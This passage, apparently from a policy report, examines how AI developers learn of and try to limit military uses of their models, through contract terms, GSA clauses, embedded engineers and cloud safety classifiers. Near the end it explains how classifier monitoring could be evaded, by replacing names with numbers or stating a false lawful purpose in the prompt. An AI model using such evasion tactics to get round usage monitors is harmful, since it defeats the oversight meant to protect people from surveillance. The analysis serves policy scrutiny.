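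The court did find it undisputed that, before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. Michael's memo called the use "clearly permitted" under the prime contractor's agreement. So the two sides seem to have agreed that the military had broken no rule, but disagreed about whether Anthropic had questioned the use.

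The reports also differ on what Anthropic asked, which bears on how it found out. Officials say it asked *whether* the military had used Claude. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s version, which SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* relays from unnamed sources, an employee asked *how*. That would mean the employee already knew or assumed that the military had used it, and nobody has said where that knowledge would have come from. None of these accounts gives Palantir's answer. It is quite possible that Anthropic learned nothing by asking and learned more from the newspapers in February.

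Whichever version is right, the raid was already over, so Anthropic could not have changed what Claude did in it, though it could have asked for more information, sought tighter terms or stopped supplying the model. Asking was also risky, because the question reached the customer and the department later used it against Anthropic.

Palantir was the obvious company to ask about military use. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" in an interview with Mathews (2026), *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. He also said the department had no plans to use these products domestically, which bears directly on Anthropic's red line about the surveillance of Americans. But the department is Palantir's customer, and a developer that relies on an integrator for information about military use is asking it to inform on its own client. A source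 told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. That confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the department told it.

Contractors sometimes ask a developer to approve a use before it happens. Albergotti writes that in September 2025 contractors for federal law-enforcement agencies asked Anthropic to allow tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic declined. This was civilian work, but it is a rare example of a developer learning of a use in time to refuse it, which was possible because the contractors chose to ask.

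### The Iran campaign

Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, hours after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had good reason to think that the military was still using its model, because Hegseth had announced that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

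Public information about what the military used Claude for comes from the press. The Intercept relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's models in the bombardment for purposes including "target identification". The military's own confirmation was more general. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using such tools, a term that could cover many products besides Claude, and said that humans make the final decisions.

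On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. On 10 June, more than three months later, The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei had told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. None of these reports establishes that Claude helped to select the school. The Next Web also reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using a platform that runs Claude. Only the platform's records could show what part Claude played in any one of those strikes.

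Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. This is hard to reconcile with his first answer. If Anthropic did not know how the military had used Claude in the strike, it had no evidence of its own that a person had made the decision, or had done more than glance at a list of coordinates. Amodei could rely on the military's general assurance about human decisions, and the policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare rather than all help with targeting. His answer is therefore a reasonable reading of the policy, given the military's description of its own practice, but it does not establish what happened at Minab.

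Anthropic could do very little in response to such news during the campaign because it had no way to shut down the deployed model. It could have tried to withdraw from the handover, but President Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" in a post if it was not helpful during the phase-out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced that post. Amodei had also promised, two days before the bombing began, to help move the department to another provider without disrupting military operations.

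### The drone-swarm trial

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a US military trial for building drone swarms was using OpenAI models whose weights the company had published. The trial belonged to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, by Sarah Shoker, discusses the report and OpenAI's reply. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left in June 2025, so she knows how the company writes its policies but was no longer there when this happened.

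On 12 February an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that any use of the models in the trial would need to comply with the company's usage policy. That leaves open whether OpenAI knew what the participants were doing with the models, and Shoker thinks the policy is unclear. Her example is a tool that turns a spoken order into digital instructions. One reader might say that such a tool helps to build a weapon, while another might treat the model as separate from the drones that carry out the order.

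OpenAI knew about the trial by 12 February, when it answered a question about it, but who told the company isn't publicly known. A participant may have asked OpenAI for help months earlier, or OpenAI may have heard of the trial from Bloomberg. Because the work was still a trial, OpenAI could still influence it by reminding the participants of its policy or refusing them technical support.

OpenAI could not take the weights back, and there may have been no contract for the trial that it could terminate. Duffy notes that when OpenAI signed a separate deal for classified networks later that month, it said it could terminate that contract if the government broke the terms.

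### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's case, though mainly about cloud storage, shows what a supplier can do when it runs the servers. The company sold Israel's defence ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. After press reports and employee complaints about the war in Gaza, it reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. On 15 May 2025 it said it had so far found no evidence that the military had used its cloud or AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

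Microsoft said in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The review's finding of "no evidence" therefore applied only to the part of the ministry's computing that Microsoft could examine.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the intelligence unit known as Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporters relied partly on unnamed sources and dated the system to 2022. Microsoft announced a new review nine days later.

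On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions held by a ministry unit that Smith did not name. He said that the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. He acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

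So Microsoft already held some of the relevant evidence before the article appeared, but it needed outsiders to show it where to look. The earlier review had covered harm to people in Gaza rather than mass surveillance, so its conclusion doesn't flatly contradict the September findings. Microsoft confirmed in broad terms how the ministry had used its services, but the claims about what was in the recordings still depend on the journalists' sources.

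Microsoft acted 50 days after the article, roughly three years after the system reportedly started. It could switch off the services because they ran in its own data centres. But the customer could also see the article, and the *Guardian* later reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August.

### Journalists as a channel

Reporters played a part in all four cases. They can find officers, officials and contractors' employees who will talk anonymously, while a supplier would have difficulty approaching the same people without seeming to spy on its customer. Reporters also ask questions that a company has to answer in public. Amodei's admission about Minab came in an interview.

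Press reports are a poor way to monitor a model, though. Sources choose what to disclose and may have a stake in the story. The official who told Axios about Anthropic's question belonged to an administration that was pressing the company to give up its limits on use. Editors are also more interested in a raid or a bombed school than in a model that has been mistranslating intercepted messages for a year. Even an accurate article seldom includes the prompt or the model version, so it gives the developer's engineers little information they can use.

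These cases are public because journalists wrote about them, so they can't show that developers usually learn of military uses from journalists. Any use that a contractor reported to a developer in confidence would be missing, as would any use that the developer never heard about. Nobody outside the military can say how many uses developers never heard about.

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that the military customer volunteered the information or that the company's own monitoring alerted it to the use. The July 2025 contracts allowed the Pentagon to brief developers on its missions, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had not discussed specific operations with the department. Once a use became public, the company's ability to stop it depended mostly on whether the company ran the computers involved.

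| Case | Who told the company | How long after the use | What it could still do | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro operation | Unclear: officials say Anthropic asked Palantir; the press later reported the use | Question soon after the raid; press reports about six weeks after | Object, renegotiate or stop supplying | Claude's use: unnamed sources. The question: Michael on the record, but Anthropic disputes his account. Anthropic's lack of objection: found by a court |
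| Iran campaign | The press, as far as is publicly known | Targeting: reports in March. Minab: Amodei still did not know in June | Very little; it could not shut down the deployed model | Targeting: press reports. Amodei's lack of knowledge: confirmed by a party. No means of shutdown: found by a court |
| Drone-swarm trial | Unknown; Bloomberg at the latest | During the trial | Invoke its policy or refuse support; it could not recall the weights | The trial: press report. OpenAI's reply: confirmed by a party, through Bloomberg |
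| Microsoft and the Israeli military | The *Guardian* and its partners; Microsoft's records then supported part of the report | About three years after the system reportedly began | Disable the services, which it did 50 days later | Use of storage and AI services, and the shutdown: confirmed by a party. Content of the recordings: press report, partly from unnamed sources |

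## What usage terms can achieve when the developer cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI both had written rules on military use before reporters asked them about Iran and the drone swarms. Those rules gave neither company information about what the military was doing. A rule can still influence a customer the developer cannot observe, but only if several other conditions are met, and classified work makes most of them hard to meet.

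### From a prohibition to a remedy

A usage term can stop a buyer who is willing to break it only if the prohibition is clear, a breach can be detected and proved in a dispute, and a remedy arrives in time to matter.

A prohibition can fail because it was drafted too vaguely. Shoker writes that AI companies deliberately keep their public descriptions of permitted uses vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. Not all of the vagueness is deliberate. Militaries and lawyers have not agreed on what adequate human supervision of an autonomous weapon involves, so a contract that requires it may only postpone the argument.

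Detection fails for the reasons that apply to Claude Gov, where Anthropic can read neither the prompts nor the risk scores.

Proving a breach is even harder. Suppose an officer tells a reporter that his unit used a model to follow Americans. The developer now has an allegation, but the prompts that would confirm it are on a classified network. The department decides who may see them, and the officer could go to prison for handing them over. Even if the department agreed about what happened, it might deny that it was a breach.

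A developer that can prove a breach may still get its remedy too late. If a model helped to choose a building to bomb, a judgment two years later can't help the people who were inside, though it may affect what the department does next time.

A failure at any of these points defeats the term, so the chances of success at each point must be multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer hears of one breach in five, can prove half of those, and obtains a remedy that hurts the buyer in half of the cases it can prove. The chance that the buyer suffers for a given breach is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

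### When a term deters

A term deters a buyer who is tempted to breach it only if

*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what the buyer loses if someone catches it, and *B* is what it gains from the breach. (This assumes that the buyer keeps the gain either way and cares only about the average result.) As an illustration, let *B* = 1 and *L* = 20. Then *p* has to exceed 1/20, or 5 per cent. "Detection" here has to mean detection that actually leads to the loss, so the developer with a 5 per cent chance of making a breach costly would fall just short.

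The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of detection. A defence department mainly stands to lose the model, if the developer can withdraw it, and to suffer some embarrassment if the story gets out. A department with three other vendors on the same network loses much less. If *L* is 2 instead of 20, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent, and if *L* is below 1, even certain detection would not deter a breach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence and intelligence agencies to update their procurement so they can quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. This has good reasons unrelated to breaking promises, but it also weakens each vendor's threat to leave.

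The longer a forbidden programme runs, the more likely the developer is to learn of it. If the chance of exposure is 1 per cent each month, and the months are independent, the chance of exposure within three years is about 30 per cent. Mass surveillance needs a long-running programme and a lot of people, so a developer has a better chance of hearing about it than about a single strike. But the buyer benefits from the programme in the meantime, reportedly for about three years in the Unit 8200 case.

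Most officials are unlike the buyer in this condition, who will break its word whenever that is to its advantage. They have to obey the law whatever the contract permits. Many take their professional duties seriously, and they work alongside lawyers whose job includes telling commanders what they may not do. Those lawyers can cite a clear term when they object to a use, even one the developer would never have found out about. An official acting in good faith may also want to know what the department promised. So a term with almost no deterrent effect could still change what officials do.

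How far this can be relied on depends on senior officials. Shoker gives two cases in which American officials stretched the rules: the Bush administration's legal memos, in which government lawyers gave permission for torture, and the Obama administration's decision to leave certain civilians out of its count of drone-strike deaths. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but Small Wars Journal judges its enforcement mechanisms thin, with no dedicated body to oversee those promises.

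OpenAI says the department told it that mass domestic surveillance is illegal and that the department had no plans to conduct it. If so, *B* is close to zero and the department would give up almost nothing by accepting a prohibition, so it is odd that it fought Anthropic so hard over one. Shoker notes that Anthropic's request on autonomous weapons was also close to existing US policy. She suggests that the two sides may have misunderstood each other, that they may have disagreed about how much human judgement a weapon needs, or that the department saw a vendor's refusal as an affront to its authority. A department can reasonably object to giving a supplier the standing to accuse it, even if it never intends to do what the terms prohibit.

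### Two ways to write a red line

According to Tillipman, Anthropic reportedly wanted the contract to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons outright, and to keep the power to enforce those limits itself. If a use had been disputed, the parties would have had to ask whether that use was mass domestic surveillance.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the company's contract, which allows the department to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow mostly refer to existing laws and policies, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an executive order on intelligence gathering, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. If a use were disputed, the parties would have to ask whether those laws and policies allowed it, which is the kind of question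 the department's lawyers answer every day.

The same post lists three red lines in plainer words, and the contract is narrower than the list.

| Subject | OpenAI's public red line | Published contract language | What the department's lawyers would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Does any law or policy of ours require human control in this case? |
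| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with the listed authorities. March: no intentional domestic surveillance | Do the authorities allow it, and did we intend it? |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones, such as a "social credit" system | No decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities | Does an authority already require a person to approve this? |

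The sentence on weapons prohibits only what the law or the department already prohibits. Shoker describes the existing American standard as "appropriate levels of human judgement", which may not amount to human control in every case. She also expects OpenAI to accept its models as part of an autonomous weapons system, as long as something else directs it. The word "unconstrained" makes the surveillance term very weak, because hardly any government programme operates without constraints, and the term might permit a large one that has a few rules.

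Anthropic's approach also has problems. An outright ban on "mass" surveillance does not specify how many people must be watched for the ban to apply. Shoker notes that Amodei was open to fully autonomous weapons in some cases once the technology became reliable enough, and she worries that companies may change their commitments for reasons outsiders cannot see. The department also has a reason to prefer existing law beyond preserving its own freedom to act, because legislators pass statutes and judges interpret them, whereas a company both writes its usage policy and decides what it means.

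Tillipman thinks the two approaches differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Under OpenAI's wording, the government interprets them first and is often the only interpreter at the moment of use, though OpenAI can disagree later.

### "Intentionally"

On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two more sentences that the department had agreed to. Tillipman attributes the change to a public backlash, which included an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott.

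The addition provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the department's understanding that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with commercially purchased personal data. The mention of purchased data is a real gain because, as Shoker observes, surveillance of Americans can run on legally acquired data, so a contract that required only lawfulness could leave this open. If a dispute reached a judge, the department would have some trouble arguing that it had understood the sentence differently.

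The word "intentionally" limits this protection. If a unit asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, the answer might include the names and movements of 40 Americans whom nobody set out to watch. The unit would then have a file on them, and the contract language does not settle whether it may keep the file or search it next month for something else. The word "deliberate" in the sentence about bought data creates the same gap. Tillipman writes that compliance can come to depend on how people describe a task rather than on what the task does. She would close the gap by defining "domestic surveillance" to cover foreseeable by-products, or by requiring special handling when they appear.

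She also questions the prohibition's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the law supports the ban or that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. She thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement better. The sentence about commercial data is evidence against that reading, since it seems to forbid something that the law may allow.

OpenAI also reports the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This promise does not appear in the two published sentences, but it is still the easiest of the commitments to check because it concerns who uses the model rather than why. Someone could detect a breach from a list of customer accounts, without reading any prompts.

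### The law as it stands today

A contract that takes its limits from the law has a weakness because the government can change the law and, much more easily, the Pentagon's own policies. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the old standards would still bind the department's use of its models if the rules changed.

The published language supports this claim only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. But the ban on directing weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires, with no date. The language cites the surveillance statutes by the years Congress first passed them, which doesn't show which version the parties meant. Congress has amended FISA, for example, many times since 1978. A clause elsewhere in the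 contract may settle which versions apply, but Tillipman thinks nobody can assess the claim without the full agreement.

This became a practical issue in June 2026, when NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. If a new version requires human control in fewer cases, OpenAI would say that the 2023 version still governs its models. The department could cite the undated sentence to argue that its current policy governs them instead.

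Even if a contract fixed the wording of every legal text it relies on, officials could still change how they interpret those texts. The two parties may agree on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but the government can adopt a different reading in a new internal legal opinion a month later. OpenAI might not learn of the opinion, because such documents are often secret.

### The order for "any lawful use" language

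The department's preference for this kind of wording is official policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told Michael's office to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, as Defense One (2026) reported. The memo's 180-day deadline passed on 8 July.

The order covers contracts with integrators as well as developers. If an integrator promises the department any lawful use but its agreement with the developer forbids some lawful uses, it can't keep both agreements. It would have to persuade the developer to drop the restrictions or find another model.

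The memo also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical limits too, including safeguards that block requests and a model's trained refusals. On that reading, a developer could delete its usage policy and still not meet the memo's requirement because of how its model behaves.

We don't know how fully Michael's office has carried out the order. OpenAI's contract contained the clause within seven weeks. Anthropic refused it, and the department moved to exclude the company. The department released almost no detail of the eight agreements of May 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the clause became universal. There is good evidence that the department insists on it with leading developers, but only poor evidence on whether every smaller AI contract had it by July.

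### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to extend the same principle to civilian agencies. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 6 March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not refuse a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model. So a supplier could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the weights, but would have had to remove a filter running around the model.

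The draft also overrode any conflicting commercial terms, including those of a developer that had no contract with the government. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it bought the model on standard online terms it could not negotiate.

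Another part of the draft would have made breaches harder to detect. It required "eyes off" handling, which meant a supplier's staff could view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each access. This is a sensible privacy rule for an agency that handles tax or medical records, but it would also have stopped a developer from reading prompts just to check whether the agency was following the developer's usage policy.

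After objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that this draft narrowed the licence to the specific purposes and scope of work set out in each contract or order. This is a kind of usage limit, and the government would find it hard to call it a private company's policy because its own contracting officer agreed to it. Venable advises developers who worry about how agencies might use their systems to look closely at how broadly each order defines the work.

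GSA issued the clause, previously a draft, on 28 September as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the clause came into force on 19 October and that a formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow. The clause governs GSA's own contracts, and GSA's officers can add it to existing ones.

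The accounts of the final text leave open the scope of the government's licence to use the model, which matters most to a developer with red lines. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the licence but does not give its scope, so it is unclear whether the narrower June wording survived. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) finds that the clause still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, so a developer cannot rely on its ordinary usage policy where it conflicts with the clause.

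The final clause gives the government several ways to monitor its suppliers. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may test a model for bias, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors must report any material change that weakens a model's safeguards within seven days. MeriTalk adds that a system working through several steps must leave an audit trail for the government, and that a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. The audit trail could be excellent evidence of a forbidden use, but the agency holds it, and these accounts don't mention any duty on the agency to tell the developer anything.

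### What a developer can do about a breach

Tillipman explains that when a developer can prove a breach of an ordinary federal contract, the dispute goes through a procedure set by the Contract Disputes Act. The developer usually has to keep performing during the dispute and can usually win only money.

Requiring a supplier to keep delivering during a dispute makes sense for most of what an army buys, since an unpaid invoice shouldn't stop ammunition deliveries. It works badly for a usage term, because the developer may have to go on supplying the model for months or years, possibly for the very use it objects to. Money is also a poor remedy for a breach. If the department has paid for every request, the developer will struggle to show what it lost from a forbidden one, apart from damage to its reputation, which a court would find hard to value.

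The government has stronger powers. It can end a contract for its own convenience, without alleging that the contractor did anything wrong, and it can order changes to the work.

Tillipman reports, citing the department's guide, that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements and that the parties have only the remedies they wrote into the agreement. This could benefit a developer that negotiates for the right to suspend service during a dispute, or for a quick decision by an arbitrator with a security clearance. But a developer that negotiates in a hurry could end up with less protection than an ordinary contractor.

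When the model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer's claim is normally against the integrator. The developer's most obvious threat is to stop supplying the integrator, but that might punish all of the integrator's customers for what one of them did.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but under ordinary federal contracts the contractor typically has to keep performing. OpenAI may have negotiated a right to terminate, but the contract language in its post contains no termination clause.

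Duffy regards termination as OpenAI's only means of enforcing its contract. It is a crude remedy because it takes the model away from every user, including those translating weather reports, and cannot undo the use that provoked it. Vague wording weakens the prohibition and also makes termination risky. A developer that terminates over "intentional" surveillance, and then fails to convince a court that the surveillance was intentional, may itself be in breach.

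The government may not let the developer withdraw, either. Duffy notes that Anthropic also assumed it was free to do so. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Since June, federal policy has opposed remedies of this sort. NSPM-11 directs national-security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. This aim is understandable, since a unit under fire cannot wait for a contract dispute to end. But a right to suspend service after a breach is, on its face, an ability to prevent use. The memorandum also directs agencies, as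 far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. If a developer tried to enforce its terms by withholding its model, the government could end the contract first.

### Contract and architecture

Tillipman argues more broadly that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract". The government and individual vendors now settle questions about surveillance, targeting and the oversight of spies in private agreements. These agreements bind only their signatories, who can rewrite them in a weekend, as happened with OpenAI's. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions instead. A statute would not let a developer see any more of a classified network, but it would apply to every vendor's model, and the government could not escape it by changing suppliers.

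OpenAI partly agrees. In its announcement, it criticised other developers for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national-security work. It said its own protections included cloud-only deployment, its safety stack and cleared staff, as well as the contract. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the deal does not provide. If a safeguard blocks a forbidden request, nobody has to detect a breach afterwards or prove it to a judge.

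Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, since it could take effect at the moment of use. But she objects that the contract also promises the department use of the models for all lawful purposes. The published language does not establish which term prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, and Hegseth's memo suggests the department would favour the lawful-purposes promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the quality of its models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the department wanted.

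## What closer collaboration lets a developer see and do

OpenAI's safety stack is one of several arrangements that give a developer more contact with military users than just selling them a model would. Company staff can also advise officials, join planning exercises or work at a military headquarters.

The best public evidence on these arrangements is more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained about the four agreements of July 2025 and their later amendments. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. The companies promised to brief the department on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and to comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to explain how adversaries of the United States use AI. In return, the department could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans. CDAO had announced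 the awards as a way to use the companies' "technology and talent", and the documents suggest that talent was a large part of what it was buying.

The companies made a firmer commitment than the department did. As The Intercept describes the papers, the companies agreed to supply their expertise, while the department only approved them to receive sensitive information. A company could provide expertise for two years and receive little information in return. The papers set out what the parties planned, so they can't show how many briefings or exercises took place.

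The table covers these channels and the closer ones OpenAI has since added. Most entries in the last column are inferences based on who controls access.

| Channel | What the developer learns | What it can change | What can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on missions and threats | The kinds of work the department has in mind | Its plans for the next model | The department stops inviting the company, or leaves a subject out |
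| Shared benchmark data | How well the model does military tasks | Training and tests for the next model | The department stops sharing or updating the data |
| Tabletop exercises | How officers might use the model under pressure | Training, instructions to the model, contract terms | The department stops including the company |
| Risk forecasting | Almost nothing about use | The department's plans, if officials believe the forecast | Officials ignore it |
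| Forward-deployed engineers | The purpose of the tools they work on | How a unit's software uses the model | Loss of clearance, access or posting |
| Cleared safety researchers | Depends on which records they may read | Safeguards and the next model | Loss of clearance, or no access to records |
| Safety stack run by the developer | Whatever shows in requests and answers | Which requests go through, if the contract allows blocking | The government refuses updates or changes supplier |

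The department can close all of a developer's channels at once by replacing it. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that all Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier.

### Briefings, test data and exercises

A developer could learn from a briefing that, for example, the Navy wants a model to summarise sonar reports. The company could then train its next model for that work, or warn that the current one is bad at it. It could also object before any unit relied on the tool, when objecting is much easier. But the provision covers only "appropriate" briefings, and the department presumably decides what is appropriate. Officials can leave out a use they don't want to disclose, and the company is unlikely to notice.

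Benchmark data would help the engineers more. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with known answers, and the agreements allow the department to share benchmarks built around its own uses. These would partly make up for the developer's inability to draw a fair sample of military requests. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that passed 600 such tasks without a mistake would have a failure rate below about 0.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, provided the tasks still resembled the real work. They will resemble it less as the enemy changes its methods and users think of new things to ask. The developer might also train the model on the tasks, deliberately or not, and a perfect score would then be very weak evidence of how the model performs in real use.

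A benchmark shows what the department wants the model to be good at, but not how anyone uses it. For example, a test of how well the model searches phone records would most likely use invented records, so the developer would not learn whether the real ones belonged to foreigners or Americans.

Under all four agreements, the companies' engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, in which people play through a simulated crisis. An exercise can show things that a benchmark misses, such as what an officer does when the model refuses, or whether he actually checks a list of targets when he has 90 seconds. An exercise might also have exposed, early and with little harm, the dispute over whether the department would have to phone Anthropic for an exception to a red line. However, the players know that the supplier is in the room, so they won't rehearse a programme that they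 want to hide from it.

The companies also promised training sessions, including several Google seminars on "responsible AI". Trainers can learn a lot from the questions people ask. But the department can do its own training. In July 2026, members of its GenAI.mil task force showed sailors at Pearl Harbor how to build AI agents.

In risk forecasting, companies tell the department how their upcoming models might fail or cause harm, so that the military can "avoid strategic surprise". Developers learn almost nothing about military use from this, though a forecast may influence that use if officials believe it. Anthropic's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare was in effect a risk forecast, and the department continued to demand all lawful uses.

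Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, distrusts developers' forecasts so far. She told The Intercept that they offer little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The AI Now Institute repeats her argument that a company reporting on its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She is right about the incentive, since predicting that the next model will be dangerously powerful also advertises it. But only the developer has seen the next model, so an independent assessor would need the developer's help. A forecast of a mundane fault, such as a tendency to miss the word "not" in long documents, would be useful to the military without promoting the model.

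### Engineers and researchers with clearances

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 extended its agreement to classified networks. Under it, the company places security-cleared *forward-deployed engineers* (employees who work inside a customer's organisation) with the military, where they help government staff install and use the system. The amendment allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

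Such an engineer can learn the purpose of a request, which the other channels rarely reveal. If she had helped set up the analyst's software in the river-crossing example, she would probably know whether the answers went into a target file and whether anyone reviewed them first. She could also change which documents the model receives, which tools it can use and where a person must approve its work.

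Secrecy rules stop her from freely telling her employer any of this. With the department's approval, she could recreate a mistake in a similar test with invented names and pass that on, so the company could fix the fault without learning about the operation. She couldn't report a breach this way, because nobody can turn a report that a unit is following Americans into a harmless test question.

Her job is also to make the system useful to the unit she works with. She might well notice an abuse, but the public descriptions of the role don't include looking for one, and she sees only that unit.

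OpenAI says that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be "in the loop". (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their designers intend.) This could mean that researchers review requests as they arrive, read a sample each month, or get a call when there is a problem. The company also says they will help improve its systems over time, which sounds more like occasional review. A researcher with access to the records of many units might spot a pattern that no single engineer could see, but OpenAI has not said whether its researchers have that access.

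The answer may be in the amendment's blacked-out "System Oversight" section. The heading suggests the parties agreed on something but doesn't show who oversees whom. The section might let OpenAI read usage records or describe how the department supervises OpenAI's staff.

The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that the two companies lack one, because OpenAI's section appears in its amendment for classified networks, and the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements when The Intercept published in September 2026.

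### What OpenAI's safety stack can verify

OpenAI says its deployment, in which it runs and updates the classifiers itself, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it does not supply a version without safety training. If the system works as described, OpenAI has some of the visibility and control that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov.

Part of the system apparently did not exist when OpenAI signed. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build". The evidence that OpenAI can verify compliance still comes mainly from the company itself.

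A classifier works best on things that show in the text. It could recognise a request for code that fires a weapon without waiting for a person, or for the names of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. A cloud system can also record which account sent each request, and when. If a follow-up based on an answer full of coordinates arrives a fifth of a second after that answer was sent, no person has read the answer. That would be good evidence that software is acting on the model's output, but it wouldn't show what the software is doing.

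Several terms in the red lines and the contract depend on facts that a single request does not contain. Surveillance is "mass" only if it covers many people, and a request to summarise one man's movements looks the same whether a unit makes it once or 100,000 times. To detect mass surveillance, the stack would have to store requests and count the people in them. Whether surveillance is "domestic" depends on where people live and their citizenship, and a name or phone number is only weak evidence of either. "Intentionally" depends on what somebody had in mind. An analyst can also type a lawful purpose into the prompt, truthfully or not, and the classifier cannot check it.

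Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that federal agencies can lawfully buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers, and that letting AI analyse it may in effect be mass surveillance of Americans. This use would be hard to catch. If a contractor replaced the names with numbers before the data reached the model, the classifier would receive a large table of times and places, much like one that tracks lorries in a war zone, although a large number of US coordinates would be a clue.

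Even a fairly accurate classifier would also raise a lot of false alarms, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose that users send 50,000 requests a day and 10 of them belong to a forbidden programme. If the classifier catches 80 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it raises

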